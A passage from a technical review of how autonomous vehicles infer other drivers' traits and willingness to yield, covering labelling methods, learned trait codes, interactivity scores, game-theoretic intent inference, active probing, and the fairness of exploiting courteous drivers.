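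The network receives the same six measurements that the algorithm used to define the groups, so high accuracy shows only that the network has learned the algorithm's boundaries. Because none of the measurements involves another car, a driver who is fast but willing to yield may end up in the same group as one who never lets anyone in.

Qiu and colleagues recognise that style differs from cooperation. They combine one score based on the driver's style and motion with another based on the distance and relative speed between the cars, and a further network weights the two. Training adjusts the scores partly by how well they help reproduce recorded lane-change decisions. The full method matched 96.98% of those decisions, but always predicting that the driver would stay in lane would have matched about 69% of the extracted samples. These figures measure how well the method imitates the driver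 changing lanes, so they do not show whether it could identify which drivers would make room.

Fixed rules can also supply labels. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) uses thresholds on speed and time to collision to pick out aggressive drivers, then clustering to identify moderate ones. The resulting dataset has 183 aggressive, 307 moderate and 138 conservative car-following samples. Again, the labels describe how fast and how close someone drives.

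Recorded outcomes, such as who went first in the lane changes that Wang and colleagues labelled, are closer to what the ego vehicle needs to know. Each of their 36 cases has 61 frames, covering the three seconds before and after the midpoint of the lane change. Nearly half of the training frames therefore show the other car already halfway into the lane, when it is largely settled who goes first. Recognising yielding in those frames is much easier than predicting it early enough for the ego vehicle to use in its decision.

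Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier neural network for freeway merging that recognised yielding with more than 99% accuracy. But it used data sent between vehicles, which an ego vehicle cannot expect to receive from an ordinary car.

*Spatio-Temporal Retrieval-based Priors for Adaptive Computational Teaching in Driving* (2026), a study on coaching human drivers, explicitly tests for yielding in recorded traffic. The test applies to two cars whose paths pass through the same area. One car counts as yielding if it reaches its lowest speed before entering the area and the other car gets there first. The method then grades the yield as conservative, neutral or aggressive by the time between the cars.

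This test is clear and needs no human judgement, but it does not show why a driver slowed. A driver who slowed for a pedestrian while another car went through could pass the test. Recordings also leave out cases where no car tried to go. If a car waited at a junction while ten drivers went past, the recording does not show which of them would have braked if it had pulled out, which is what an ego vehicle has to judge.

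A newer option is to have an AI model describe the encounter. For *InterScenes*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,190 encounters in Shanghai from a car with its assisted-driving function switched on. Each lasted 20 seconds, and 42.9% took place at intersections. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, used video frames and the vehicles' measured paths to write a description of how each encounter developed.

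Two people checked the descriptions, including who yielded and who passed, against the recordings. They judged 88.6% of them correct, compared with 73.4% when the model had only the video. The measured paths helped, as Ma and colleagues' graph did, because who is giving way depends on how two cars move relative to each other. Tian and colleagues used the descriptions to test planning systems and generate scenarios, but the descriptions could also serve as labels for training an estimator of yielding.

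Such an estimator would need cleaner labels than the model produces unaided. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random. Drivers who are certain to yield will then be labelled "yield" only 90% of the time, so the estimator learns to give a probability of at most 0.9. In the earlier decision problem with a crash penalty of 200, the ego vehicle should turn only if it is more than about 99.3% certain that the other driver will yield. The vehicle would therefore wait for every driver, however obvious the driver's intention. Tian and colleagues corrected the errors their checkers found, but checking by hand brings back much of the expense automatic labelling was meant to avoid.

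## Learning traits from unlabelled trajectories

Whether recorded drivers are labelled by hand, by fixed rules or by clustering, someone must first decide what counts as style, even if only by choosing which measurements to cluster. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid that decision by training a neural network, without labels, to compress each driver's trajectory into two numbers, which they gave to the ego vehicle's policy. They used simulated trajectories and left real traffic to future work, but the method doesn't need any information about the drivers that only a simulator could provide.

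### Compressing a trajectory into two numbers

Liu and colleagues ran the T-intersection simulator without the ego vehicle and recorded all the cars. At each moment, they recorded how far each car had travelled since the recording began and how far it was from the car in front. They turned all the trajectories to face the same way and left out the lane, so that the network could not sort cars by direction. They also left out speed, which they consider hard to measure accurately on real roads, although a network can compute it from successive positions.

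The network is a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses its input and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the compressed version. It processes a trajectory in four steps:

1. The encoder, a GRU, reads the trajectory one moment at a time and carries a summary forward.
2. After the last moment, a further layer turns the summary into two means, μ, and two spreads, σ.
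3. The network draws two numbers at random from bell curves with those means and spreads. These numbers are the latent representation, or code, *z*.
4. The decoder, another GRU, rebuilds the trajectory one moment at a time. At each step it receives the code and the measurements that it has just produced, but never the true ones.

This decoder receives the code at every step, rather than only at the start as many decoders do, because Liu and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays the same throughout an episode.

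Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2 + \beta\, D_{KL}, \qquad D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The first term is the distance between the original trajectory *x* and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on the code, weighted by β. It is zero when both means are 0 and both spreads are 1, and it grows as the means move away from 0 or the spreads shrink. A moderate penalty keeps the codes close together, without gaps, so that neighbouring codes represent similar driving. If the penalty is too strong, every trajectory gets the same code, so the code carries no information.

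A trajectory of 50 moments contains 100 measurements, so a two-number code cannot record every movement. Training therefore favours codes that keep the information that most reduces the error in reconstructing the trajectory.

### Why rebuilding a trajectory favours lasting traits

Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, had already trained an encoder without labels to make simulated traffic more lifelike. The encoder converts five seconds of a car's surroundings and actions into a code. A network with no memory then uses the code and the car's current surroundings to predict the driver's acceleration and turn rate at that moment.

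Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each recorded action *a* in its situation *s*. Calculating this probability means averaging over every possible code, which is generally intractable. Morton and Kochenderfer instead derived a lower bound that needs only samples from the encoder:

$$\log p(a_t \mid s_t) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p\right)$$

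Here *q* is the encoder's distribution over codes for the trajectory, *p* is the standard normal distribution, and π is the network that predicts actions. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the left, so raising it raises the minimum value the left can take. In practice, they had to give the penalty much less than its full weight, because otherwise making the codes alike improved the objective more than predicting better did. They increased the weight gradually to 0.05.

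Liu and colleagues argue that predicting single actions leads the encoder to keep short-lived information, such as whether the car is braking, and lose the trait. In their simulator, for example, an aggressive driver might follow steadily 0.4 metres behind the car in front and a conservative driver 0.6 metres behind, with neither accelerating. A network that receives the current gap can predict zero acceleration for both without using the code. The trajectory decoder never receives the true gap, so it can reproduce the two gaps only if the code distinguishes them.

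Small lasting differences also add up over a trajectory. If the code implies a speed that is off by 0.6 metres per second, the car's reconstructed position is off by 6 centimetres after a tenth of a second and by 3 metres after five seconds.

Predicting single actions can still reveal a trait if the trait changes what drivers do in the same situation. Morton and Kochenderfer showed this on a simulated oval track with 33 cars and four classes of driver.

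| Class | Desired speed | Minimum gap | Time gap | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 1 m/s² |
| Tailgater | 15 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 1 m/s² |
| Speeder | 30 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 5 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 30 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 5 m/s² |

At 20 metres per second on an empty stretch, a passive driver brakes and an aggressive one accelerates. The surroundings are identical, so the network cannot predict the action without the code. The encoder mapped the four classes to largely separate regions of the code, although it was not given labels or the number of classes. The code also controlled the simulated driving. When Morton and Kochenderfer set it by hand for cars starting at about 20 metres per second, the cars settled near 10, 15 or 30 metres per second, depending on the setting.

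These classes are far apart, and the trajectories used to map the codes came from runs in which every car belonged to the same class. This meant that no aggressive driver was stuck behind a passive one, a situation that would have made the two look alike. The test was therefore easy, but the result still rules out the broad claim that single-action prediction cannot find traits.

Rebuilding whole trajectories has its own weakness, because training favours codes that capture anything affecting the path. Liu and colleagues found that their codes also varied with average speed, which is related to the driver, and with whether the car in front had left the simulated road, which is not.

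### How hard the classification test was

Liu and colleagues collected about 696,000 trajectories and used two thirds for training and one third for testing. To test whether the codes contained the trait, they froze the encoder and trained a classifier that separates the two types of driver with a straight line through the map of codes. They used trait labels with their own encoder only in this step. The classifier was right 98.08% of the time, compared with 60.22% for codes from their version of Morton and Kochenderfer's method.

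The second figure describes that version, not the original system. In *VAE trait inference*, the code that Liu and colleagues released, one setting replaces the recurrent decoder with a network without memory, and the rest of the training program is shared. The comparison is therefore a fairly direct test of the decoder, although the encoder in the memoryless version also received each car's acceleration. Both methods used the same penalty weight, a million times smaller than the 0.05 in Morton and Kochenderfer's original work, so their method was not running with the settings they had chosen. The reconstruction loss has different units, so the ratio does not measure how much weaker the penalty was.

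The 98% figure also comes from the easier of the two T-intersection simulators. There, a rule that labelled every driver with a gap above 0.5 metres conservative would correctly classify almost anyone following another car steadily. The figure is therefore not comparable with results from Ma and colleagues' simulator, where the gaps overlap.

A fairer comparison is within the easier simulator, where a classifier that Liu and colleagues trained with trait labels reached 96%, no better than the unlabelled codes. Most of the ambiguous cases were very short trajectories or drivers whose gaps were near the boundary between the two types.

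Neither figure measures how well the code predicts yielding. The ego vehicle was absent when Liu and colleagues recorded the trajectories, so no driver in the training data yielded to it or refused to. The code is informative about yielding only because every driver in the simulator who keeps a long gap also yields. Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied the correlation between driver parameters in their freeway simulations, and this is the extreme case. If half of the drivers with short gaps were willing to yield, the codes would be just as clearly separated on the map but much less useful for predicting yielding.

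### A penalty too weak to matter

The penalty is meant to keep codes within about 2 or 3 of zero, and its weight β was 5 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose the encoder placed a trajectory's code at 100 on both axes, with spreads of 0.01. The *D*<sub>KL</sub> would be about 10,000, which adds 0.0005 to the loss after multiplying by β. If the trajectories are in metres, half a millimetre of reconstruction error would add the same amount.

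In effect, the network was an ordinary autoencoder whose only constraint was its two-number code. This is enough to separate two types of driver, and with a weak penalty the code cannot collapse and become uninformative. But almost nothing in the training forces neighbouring codes to represent similar driving, so an unusual driver could get a code that the policy was not trained on or one that belongs to a different kind of driver. The spreads are also a poor measure of uncertainty, since the network can shrink them with almost no penalty.

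The policy receives only the drawn code, without the spreads. It can learn that codes in the region where the two types overlap belong to ambiguous drivers, but it has no separate measure of confidence. The lack of one would be a serious gap under a realistic crash penalty, because the ego vehicle should then go only when it is almost certain that a driver will yield.

### Driving with the code

Liu and colleagues then trained policies for ten million steps with the encoder frozen. At regular intervals, the encoder used the latest stretch of each nearby car's trajectory to update that car's code, but only for cars in lanes that the ego vehicle had not yet crossed.

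The policy is a GRU with an attention module. For each car, the module combines the car's position and code with the ego vehicle's position and velocity, then compares the result with the average over all cars to produce a weight. The GRU receives the weighted sum along with the ego vehicle's state. A car about to reach the crossing point can therefore get a much larger weight than one still far away.

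Liu and colleagues used three traffic mixes, in which each driver had a 25%, 40% or 60% chance of being conservative. Two given drivers, one in each lane, have about a 6%, 16% or 36% chance, respectively, of both being conservative.

Each policy drove 500 test episodes per mix. The policy that used the codes came closest to the oracle in all three mixes, with a completion rate 2 percentage points lower on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to ambiguous drivers and to the codes being noisier than true labels. A policy with no trait information did worse, although it had learned to infer some of the traits on its own. The codes from the single-action method also gave worse results, especially when conservative drivers were rare. Liu and colleagues suggest that an uninformative code distracts the policy, which must still infer the traits itself while processing unhelpful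 inputs.

The 2-point gap is too small to interpret closely. If a policy completes 90% of 500 episodes, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a 2-point difference between two policies in a single mix could easily be due to chance. Training adds more variation. According to the notes to *VAE trait inference*, results depend on the random seed and on settings that Liu and colleagues did not have the resources to search thoroughly.

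Removing the attention module lowered the completion rate by 3 to 14 points, more than the average gap to the oracle. In this simulator, using the trait estimates better therefore raised the completion rate more than perfect estimates would have.

### True or inferred traits in training

Liu and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues about whether to train a policy on drivers' true traits. Liu and colleagues trained one policy on true traits, following Ma and colleagues, and tested it with the 96% accurate classifier. The policy and the classifier worked well separately, but together they completed significantly fewer turns. When Li and colleagues compared configurations, however, training on true traits worked better than training on estimates.

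Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a policy trained on true traits learns to trust them completely. In their simulator a conservative driver always yields, so the policy can rely on the label "conservative" during training. In testing, however, the classifier sometimes gives that label to aggressive drivers. If it is equally accurate for both types, a driver it labels conservative is conservative 97% of the time in the mix with the fewest aggressive drivers, but only 89% of the time in the mix with the most, because there are more of them to mislabel. True traits also stay fixed during an episode, whereas estimates may change from one moment to the next, so a policy trained on true traits has no chance to learn how to handle a changing label.

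Li and colleagues' explanation is that their estimator starts from scratch at the same time as the policy, so its first estimates are little better than guesses. A policy that relies on them learns the wrong behaviour, and the meaning of its inputs keeps changing as the estimator improves. Li and colleagues compare using true traits to teacher forcing, which stabilises recurrent networks by feeding them the correct previous output during training instead of their own.

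| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator while the policy learns | fully trained and frozen | still learning |
| What the policy trained on estimates receives | a code of two continuous numbers | estimated trait and intention |
| What the policy trained on the truth receives | true trait | true trait and intention |
| Does the trait settle whether a driver yields? | yes | no, 90% or 10% yield |
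| Which policy completed more turns | trained on estimates | trained on the truth |

The results are compatible once we consider whether the estimator had finished training. A fully trained estimator still makes errors, but their pattern is stable, so a policy can learn how far to trust its estimates. If the estimator is still training, the policy learns from errors that will later disappear. Training the policy on true traits would then work better than using estimates from a partly trained estimator, but worse than using estimates from a fully trained one.

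That reading is likely but unproven, because Liu and colleagues changed more than one thing at a time. Their policy trained on codes received information about speed and borderline cases, while the policy trained on true traits received only a two-valued label. The richer input may account for some of the advantage. Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, changing only whether the policy's training inputs were true or inferred, but their result applies only to estimators that are still learning. Training one policy on the estimates of a finished, frozen estimator and another on the true traits would settle the question, but neither team did this.

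Li and colleagues also ran Liu and colleagues' method in a simplified T-intersection, where their full system did better. Their system also used path forecasts and interactivity scores, so the comparison does not show which training inputs are better. They found that most of their system's collisions came from wrong estimates of internal states and inaccurate path forecasts, which fits the concern that a policy trained on true internal states performs badly when given wrong estimates.

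On present evidence, it makes sense to train the estimator first, freeze it, and then train the policy on its estimates. If the policy rarely completes a turn early in training, it could start with true traits and switch to estimates later, but only if true traits are available.

### Codes learned from recorded drivers

Later work applies unlabelled codes to recorded traffic. Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving*, used car-following data from NGSIM to build more realistic simulated drivers. Their encoder does not rebuild anything. They cut two separate half-second stretches from each trajectory and train the encoder to give similar codes to stretches from the same trajectory and different codes to stretches from different ones. This is contrastive learning, and the loss is

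$$L = -\log \frac{f(x, y_+)}{\sum_{y} f(x, y)}$$

where *f* measures similarity, *x* and *y*₊ come from the same trajectory, and the sum runs over *y*₊ and the stretches from all the other trajectories in the batch. With 128 candidates, the loss is about 4.9 if the encoder finds them all equally similar to *x*, and it approaches zero as the right one stands out. Kujanpää and colleagues then round each code to one of 256 possible styles.

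How Kujanpää and colleagues trained their policy bears on the dispute about true and inferred traits. They froze the encoder and trained the policy with styles computed from the driver's true trajectory, including the part the policy had to imitate. They chose this because it makes learning easier and discourages the policy from ignoring the style. In testing, a separate network guessed the style from the first half second, and the guess stayed fixed for the rest of the run.

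The arrangement worked in a simulator that recreated the four NGSIM sites, two freeways and two city streets. The simulated drivers crashed in 4.0% of 20-second runs, compared with 6.3% for a similar policy without styles, and their driving was closer to the recordings. When Kujanpää and colleagues replaced the guessed styles with random ones, the average crash rate rose to 7.2%, though with a wide margin of error. A policy trained on true codes can therefore tolerate imperfect guesses, but the benefit seems to vanish when the guesses are random. Kujanpää and colleagues did not test a policy trained on the guessed styles. They also studied how to imitate drivers, which is a different task from deciding when to turn.

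Contrastive learning can also fail to capture driver traits. Two half-second stretches of one trajectory share a road, a level of traffic and often a speed, so an encoder can match them on those features alone. Liu and colleagues avoided contrastive learning for the related reason that its results depend heavily on which examples the encoder learns to tell apart.

In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) measured how much of an apparent driving style comes from such conditions. (This is a different team from the one that calculated SVO from two speeds.) They collected 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people in 115 car models. One of their encoders learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of the recordings, much as Liu and colleagues' network rebuilt trajectories. Another learned from labels identifying the driver. They tested whether the encoders' codes could show that two recordings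 came from the same person, using drivers who were not in the training data.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of one-minute recordings matched for car model, driving situation, speed range and, where it applied, following distance. Each score below is the chance that a pair from the same driver looks more alike than a pair from different drivers, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis for comparing drivers | Unmatched | Matched |
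|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked driving statistics | 0.707 | 0.550 |
| Code learned without labels | 0.907 | 0.740 |
| Code learned from driver identities | 0.935 | 0.811 |

Much of what the unlabelled code captured was therefore the car and the conditions. The drop may overstate the problem, because a driver's usual speed and following distance are part of their style, and matching on them removes some of what the code should detect. The unmatched test also allowed five minutes of driving to establish what each person was like. A score of 0.740 is still well above chance, so unlabelled training found something particular to the driver.

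The hand-picked statistics performed close to chance once the conditions matched. Labels made by clustering drivers on their average speed and acceleration may therefore reflect the traffic more than the driver.

Labels identifying the driver helped most under matched conditions, and producing them doesn't require anyone to judge what counts as aggressive. They are easy to collect when a car records its own driver's trips, but not when an ego vehicle observes other drivers at an intersection, because it usually sees a stranger for a few seconds and can't recognize that driver later.

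A code that identifies drivers well also does not necessarily help predict their driving. When Wang and colleagues gave a motion predictor the code that was best at identifying drivers, its error rose by 0.2%. A code computed from a few minutes of the driver's earlier driving reduced the error by 0.4% to 1.4% when fed into the predictor in a suitable way. These figures cover acceleration and steering over the next few seconds of ordinary driving, where the current situation already determines most of what happens. A code could improve predictions more when a driver is choosing whether to let someone in, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Kujanpää and colleagues tested their codes on that choice.

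## How the ego vehicle changes what the other driver does

A driver's willingness to yield can be observed only when someone else wants the gap, and it depends on what the driver expects the other car to do. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 50 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator responded to three kinds of autonomous car at a four-way intersection with yield signs. One kind always yielded, one never did, and one used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. The autonomous car matched the driver's speed on the approach, so both arrived at about the same time.

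| Autonomous car | Human went first, all trials | When the human had right of way | When the car had right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 76% of 199 | 81% | 72% |
| Imitates human drivers | 58% of 200 | 69% | 45% |
| Never yields | 5% of 195 | 5% | 4% |

People had little choice but to yield to the car that never yielded, since going first risked a crash. An estimator trained only on those encounters would therefore classify nearly everyone as courteous. If it were trained instead on encounters with the always-yielding car, it would predict that most people go first. The car's behaviour also had more effect than the right of way on whether people yielded.

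### Measuring the ego vehicle's influence

Li and colleagues use counterfactual prediction, forecasting what would happen without the ego vehicle, to estimate how much it affects each nearby road user. The ego vehicle's own driving data contains no examples of this because the vehicle is always present, so they train one predictor on simulated traffic without an ego vehicle and then freeze it. A second predictor starts from the same weights and learns from traffic that includes the ego vehicle.

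Each forecast is a bell curve around the predicted position, with the same fixed variance σ² in both predictors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between them. For a single coordinate *x*, with mean μ₁ when the ego vehicle is present and μ₂ when it is absent, this gives

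$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(x-\mu_2)^2 - (x-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The average of (*x* − μ₁)² is σ², and the average of (*x* − μ₂)² is σ² + (μ₁ − μ₂)². Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Adding this up over all coordinates and future moments gives the squared distance between the two predicted paths, divided by 2σ². Since 2σ² is the same for every car, Li and colleagues drop it. What remains is the interactivity score of road user *i*:

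$$w_i = \left\lVert \hat\mu_i^{\text{with ego}} - \hat\mu_i^{\text{without ego}} \right\rVert^2$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, and the predictors forecast its position one, two and three seconds ahead. Without the ego vehicle, it would cover 8, 16 and 24 metres. If the driver braked at 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle, the car would cover 6.5, 10 and 10.7 metres. The score is the sum of the squared differences, 1.5² + 6² + 13.3², or about 216.

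The score does not indicate whether the driver reacts by slowing down or speeding up. A driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² to shut the ego vehicle out would cover 9, 20 and 33 metres and get a score of 98. Li and colleagues interpret a high score as a better chance of negotiating with the driver, but this driver is refusing to negotiate.

The score also mixes the size of a reaction with its probability. Each predictor gives a single average path, so if the braking driver is only 50% likely to brake, the predicted difference halves and the score falls to a quarter, or 54. A smaller reaction that is certain to happen could produce the same score.

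Low scores can also have several causes. In the test run with pedestrians on the crosswalk, described earlier, the two aggressive drivers had low scores because they had to stop whether or not the ego vehicle was there. A conservative driver already in the ego vehicle's path had a low score because the ego vehicle could no longer affect that driver, while another conservative driver further back had a high score. An aggressive driver who had a clear road and ignored the ego vehicle would also score low. The policy can distinguish these cases only by combining the score with the cars' positions and the inferred traits and intentions.

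The score is also limited as a guide to whether to turn, because it compares the ego vehicle's presence with its absence, while the ego vehicle has to choose between going and waiting. The predictor behind the score uses past movements as input, not planned actions. A driver who would brake only if the ego vehicle pulled out may therefore have a low score while the ego vehicle waits at the line.

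### What path prediction and the score added

Li and colleagues added the components one at a time at a simulated four-way intersection, starting with a policy that already used inferred traits and intentions. Adding path prediction raised the completion rate and reduced collisions and timeouts. Adding the interactivity score improved performance further, and the full system did best. Its policy receives the scores but not the predicted paths, so prediction helps by improving the estimates of traits and intentions and by supplying the scores.

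The last step changed two things at once, because the scores also weight the errors in training the predictor:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left\lVert \hat\mu_i^{\text{with ego}} - x_i \right\rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the path the road user actually took, and *n* is the number of road users. With scores of 200 and 2, an error of 1 metre for the first car counts as much as an error of 10 metres for the second. Training therefore focuses on the cars the ego vehicle is most likely to affect. When Li and colleagues weighted all errors equally but kept the scores as an input to the policy, the system did worse, so part of the gain came from better forecasts, not only from giving the policy the scores.

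A potential weakness of this weighting is that the weights come from the network's own predictions. If the network fails to predict that a driver will react, that driver gets a low weight and the mistake gets little correction. The weighting still helped in Li and colleagues' tests, where the simulated drivers react consistently.

### When each driver is guessing about the other

Whether a driver yields also depends on what that driver thinks the ego vehicle will do. *How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) mentions a Waymo car that got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never came to a full stop. The car treated their creeping as a sign that they meant to go first, so it kept waiting.

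Ren and colleagues simulate two cars whose paths cross at an intersection without a stop sign. Each car balances safety against progress. Ren and colleagues call the weight on progress the driver's intent, though it is closer to a trait, since drivers with a low weight are mild and those with a high weight are aggressive. Neither car has access to the other's weight on progress. To interpret the other driver's behaviour, the ego vehicle has to consider both how aggressive that driver is and how aggressive that driver thinks the ego vehicle is.

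The ego vehicle calculates the Nash equilibrium for each combination. At one moment in the simulation, the equilibria predicted the following movements for the other car over the next 100 steps, with distances in the simulator's own units.

| The other driver is | The other driver thinks the ego vehicle is | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| mild | mild | 0 |
| mild | aggressive | 0 |
| aggressive | mild | 5 |
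| aggressive | aggressive | 1 |

The other car was moving at a rate of 1. Only an aggressive driver who thinks the ego vehicle is aggressive would do that, so an ego vehicle that considers all four combinations correctly identifies the driver as aggressive. But a mild ego vehicle that assumes everyone knows it is mild predicts a rate of 0 from a mild driver and 5 from an aggressive one. Since 1 is closer to 0, it classifies the driver as mild. In the simulation, this ego vehicle kept approaching for about 20 more steps before it corrected this estimate and backed off.

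An aggressive driver who slows down out of caution can therefore look courteous. This is another case of a driver model leaving out the real reason for an action.

*Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, a later paper by the same group (Wang, Ren and colleagues), used 50 simulated encounters for each combination of drivers to test how much this matters. The table shows the average probability that the ego vehicle assigned to the other driver's true type.

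| Ego vehicle | Other driver | Allows for being misread | Assumes its intent is known | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | mild | 73% | 53% | 0.03 |
| mild | aggressive | 84% | 74% | 0.11 |
| aggressive | mild | 82% | 85% | 0.62 |
| aggressive | aggressive | 81% | 75% | 0.39 |

The difference was statistically significant only when both drivers were mild. A mild ego vehicle facing an aggressive driver, the case that motivated the method, showed a 10-point gain that was not significant. However, the *p*-values do not fit the rest of the table, because a 10-point difference would be highly significant with 50 pairs and the standard deviations in the paper. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its reliability is unclear.

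The same paper describes a collision caused by a different wrong assumption. The other car could accelerate and brake only a tenth as hard as the ego vehicle, which had no information about this limit. The ego vehicle treated the car's slow acceleration as a sign of yielding. It pulled out, and the other car could not stop in time.

A planner that models what the other driver thinks of the ego vehicle can also exploit that belief. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, two mild cars that only reacted to each other kept slowing down and speeding up without end. A planner that anticipated the other driver's reaction broke the deadlock by acting aggressively, which convinced the mild driver to yield. The same tactic failed against an extremely aggressive driver, and the ego vehicle had to back out after entering the intersection.

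### Edging forward to see the reaction

The ego vehicle can also use its movements to learn about a driver. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, call this active information gathering. Their planner adds a reward for reducing uncertainty to the usual reward for driving well:

$$r = \left[H(b_{\text{old}}) - H(b_{\text{new}})\right] + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}, \qquad H(b) = -\sum_z b(z)\log b(z)$$

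*H* is the entropy of the belief, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one possibility is certain. The constant λ sets the weight given to the driving task. To predict what an action will reveal, the planner assumes the driver knows the ego vehicle's next few movements and chooses the best response.

Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the ego vehicle stays at the line, it learns nothing, because both kinds of driver carry on. Suppose that when it edges forward, 90% of attentive drivers slow down, compared with 20% of distracted ones. Seeing the driver slow down then raises the probability of "attentive" to 82%, and seeing no reaction lowers it to 11%. On average, the entropy falls to about 0.6 bits, so edging forward gains about 0.4 bits of information.

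This addresses the weakness of QMDP, which assigns no value to gathering information. But the planner assigns value to information even when it would not change the decision. If the ego vehicle is going to wait anyway, edging forward disturbs the other driver without improving the decision. A full POMDP solution would avoid this, because it counts information as valuable only for the better decisions it allows, but it is much harder to compute.

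Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The autonomous car tested them by nudging into their lane on a highway, braking in front of them, or edging into an intersection. In all three scenarios, it identified whether they were distracted more accurately than a car that only watched. At the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let the autonomous car through. When the driver was distracted, the autonomous car stopped and even backed up.

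The experiment supports the idea that a small nudge from the ego vehicle can reveal a difference between drivers that watching them does not. However, eight people are too few to show how drivers in general would respond, and attention is not the same as willingness to yield. Sadigh and colleagues note that an attentive driver may respond to a nudge by slowing down or by speeding up. Edging forward can show that a driver has noticed the ego vehicle, but the decision to turn depends on which of these the driver does.

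*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer study, found that active information gathering improved efficiency as well as estimation. The planner also learned to reverse slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. This signal emerged without being programmed, because the planner took into account how people would respond. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also reports better results than passive learning, but only in simulation. Like the 2016 method, it assumes that the driver's way of responding stays the same during the encounter.

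### Whether it is fair to press courteous drivers

An ego vehicle that recognises courteous drivers will turn in front of them and wait for everyone else. In the T-intersection simulators, the conservative drivers therefore bear all the delay. Each delay may last only a few seconds, but a large fleet using the same policy would impose it at every junction. Courteous drivers might become less courteous in response. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that probing could make a defensive driver more aggressive, and that they did not test whether people would accept being probed. If drivers' behaviour did change, the estimator's training data would become less reliable.

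People already rely on each other's courtesy, and a driver who lets someone in has chosen to do so if refusing would have been safe. A driver can safely refuse a car that edges forward, stays out of the driver's path and stops if nobody makes room. The bluffing car in Ren and colleagues' simulation got its gap by making the other driver expect a crash, so the driver's yielding was hardly voluntary.

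Other drivers may take advantage of an ego vehicle that always waits. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps around an autonomous vehicle. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed this to people exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving. The paper also cites Millard-Ball's game-theoretic argument that if autonomous vehicles always yield, everyone else's best strategy is to take the gap. Consistent with this argument, Broaddus and colleagues found that people went first far more often against the car that always yielded. This is a good reason for an ego vehicle to claim its turn sometimes, but it does not justify claiming it mainly from the people most likely to give way.

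Another objection is that assertive movements may startle people. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert recommended smooth merging and gradual braking because sudden movements could startle or confuse other road users. Another expert advised against unnecessary yielding because it could confuse the car's passengers.

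Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, measured how people respond to changes in an autonomous car's speed. Nineteen people in a driving simulator made 3,800 decisions about whether to turn left in front of the approaching autonomous car. The autonomous car had the right of way, which reverses the roles in the ego vehicle's usual problem. The table compares each manoeuvre with holding a constant speed.

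| What the autonomous car did | Odds that the human turned first |
|---|---|
| Braked for 1 second, then regained its speed | 1.6 times as high |
| Braked for 2 seconds | 4.5 times as high |
| Accelerated for 1 second, then slowed to its original speed | no clear effect |
| Accelerated for 2 seconds | about half as high |

The participants could press a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed confusing, weird or unintuitive. They pressed it most often when the car braked for two seconds, and mainly when they had decided to wait. Slowing down to help another driver can therefore cause confusion too, particularly when that driver has already decided not to go. The experiment did not include a car edging out of a side road, so it does not show how people would react to the kind of probing Sadigh and colleagues propose.

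Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) write in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that few researchers who design interactive controllers ask the other drivers about the experience. They had people interact with a controller developed by Sadigh and colleagues in a simulated highway merge, and used merges between two human drivers as a baseline. Besides merging success, they measured perceived safety, workload and opinions of the other car's behaviour, and found important differences in the drivers' experience that a count of successful merges would miss.

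Designers can also include the effect on the other driver in the planner's objective. Wang, Ren and colleagues add a penalty for leaving the other driver worse off than under the most favourable plan that would still be rational for the ego vehicle. Considering only rational plans keeps the ego vehicle from being too polite. When it was much closer to the intersection than the other car, their definition of courtesy let it go first, as the other driver would have expected, whereas an earlier definition made it brake hard.

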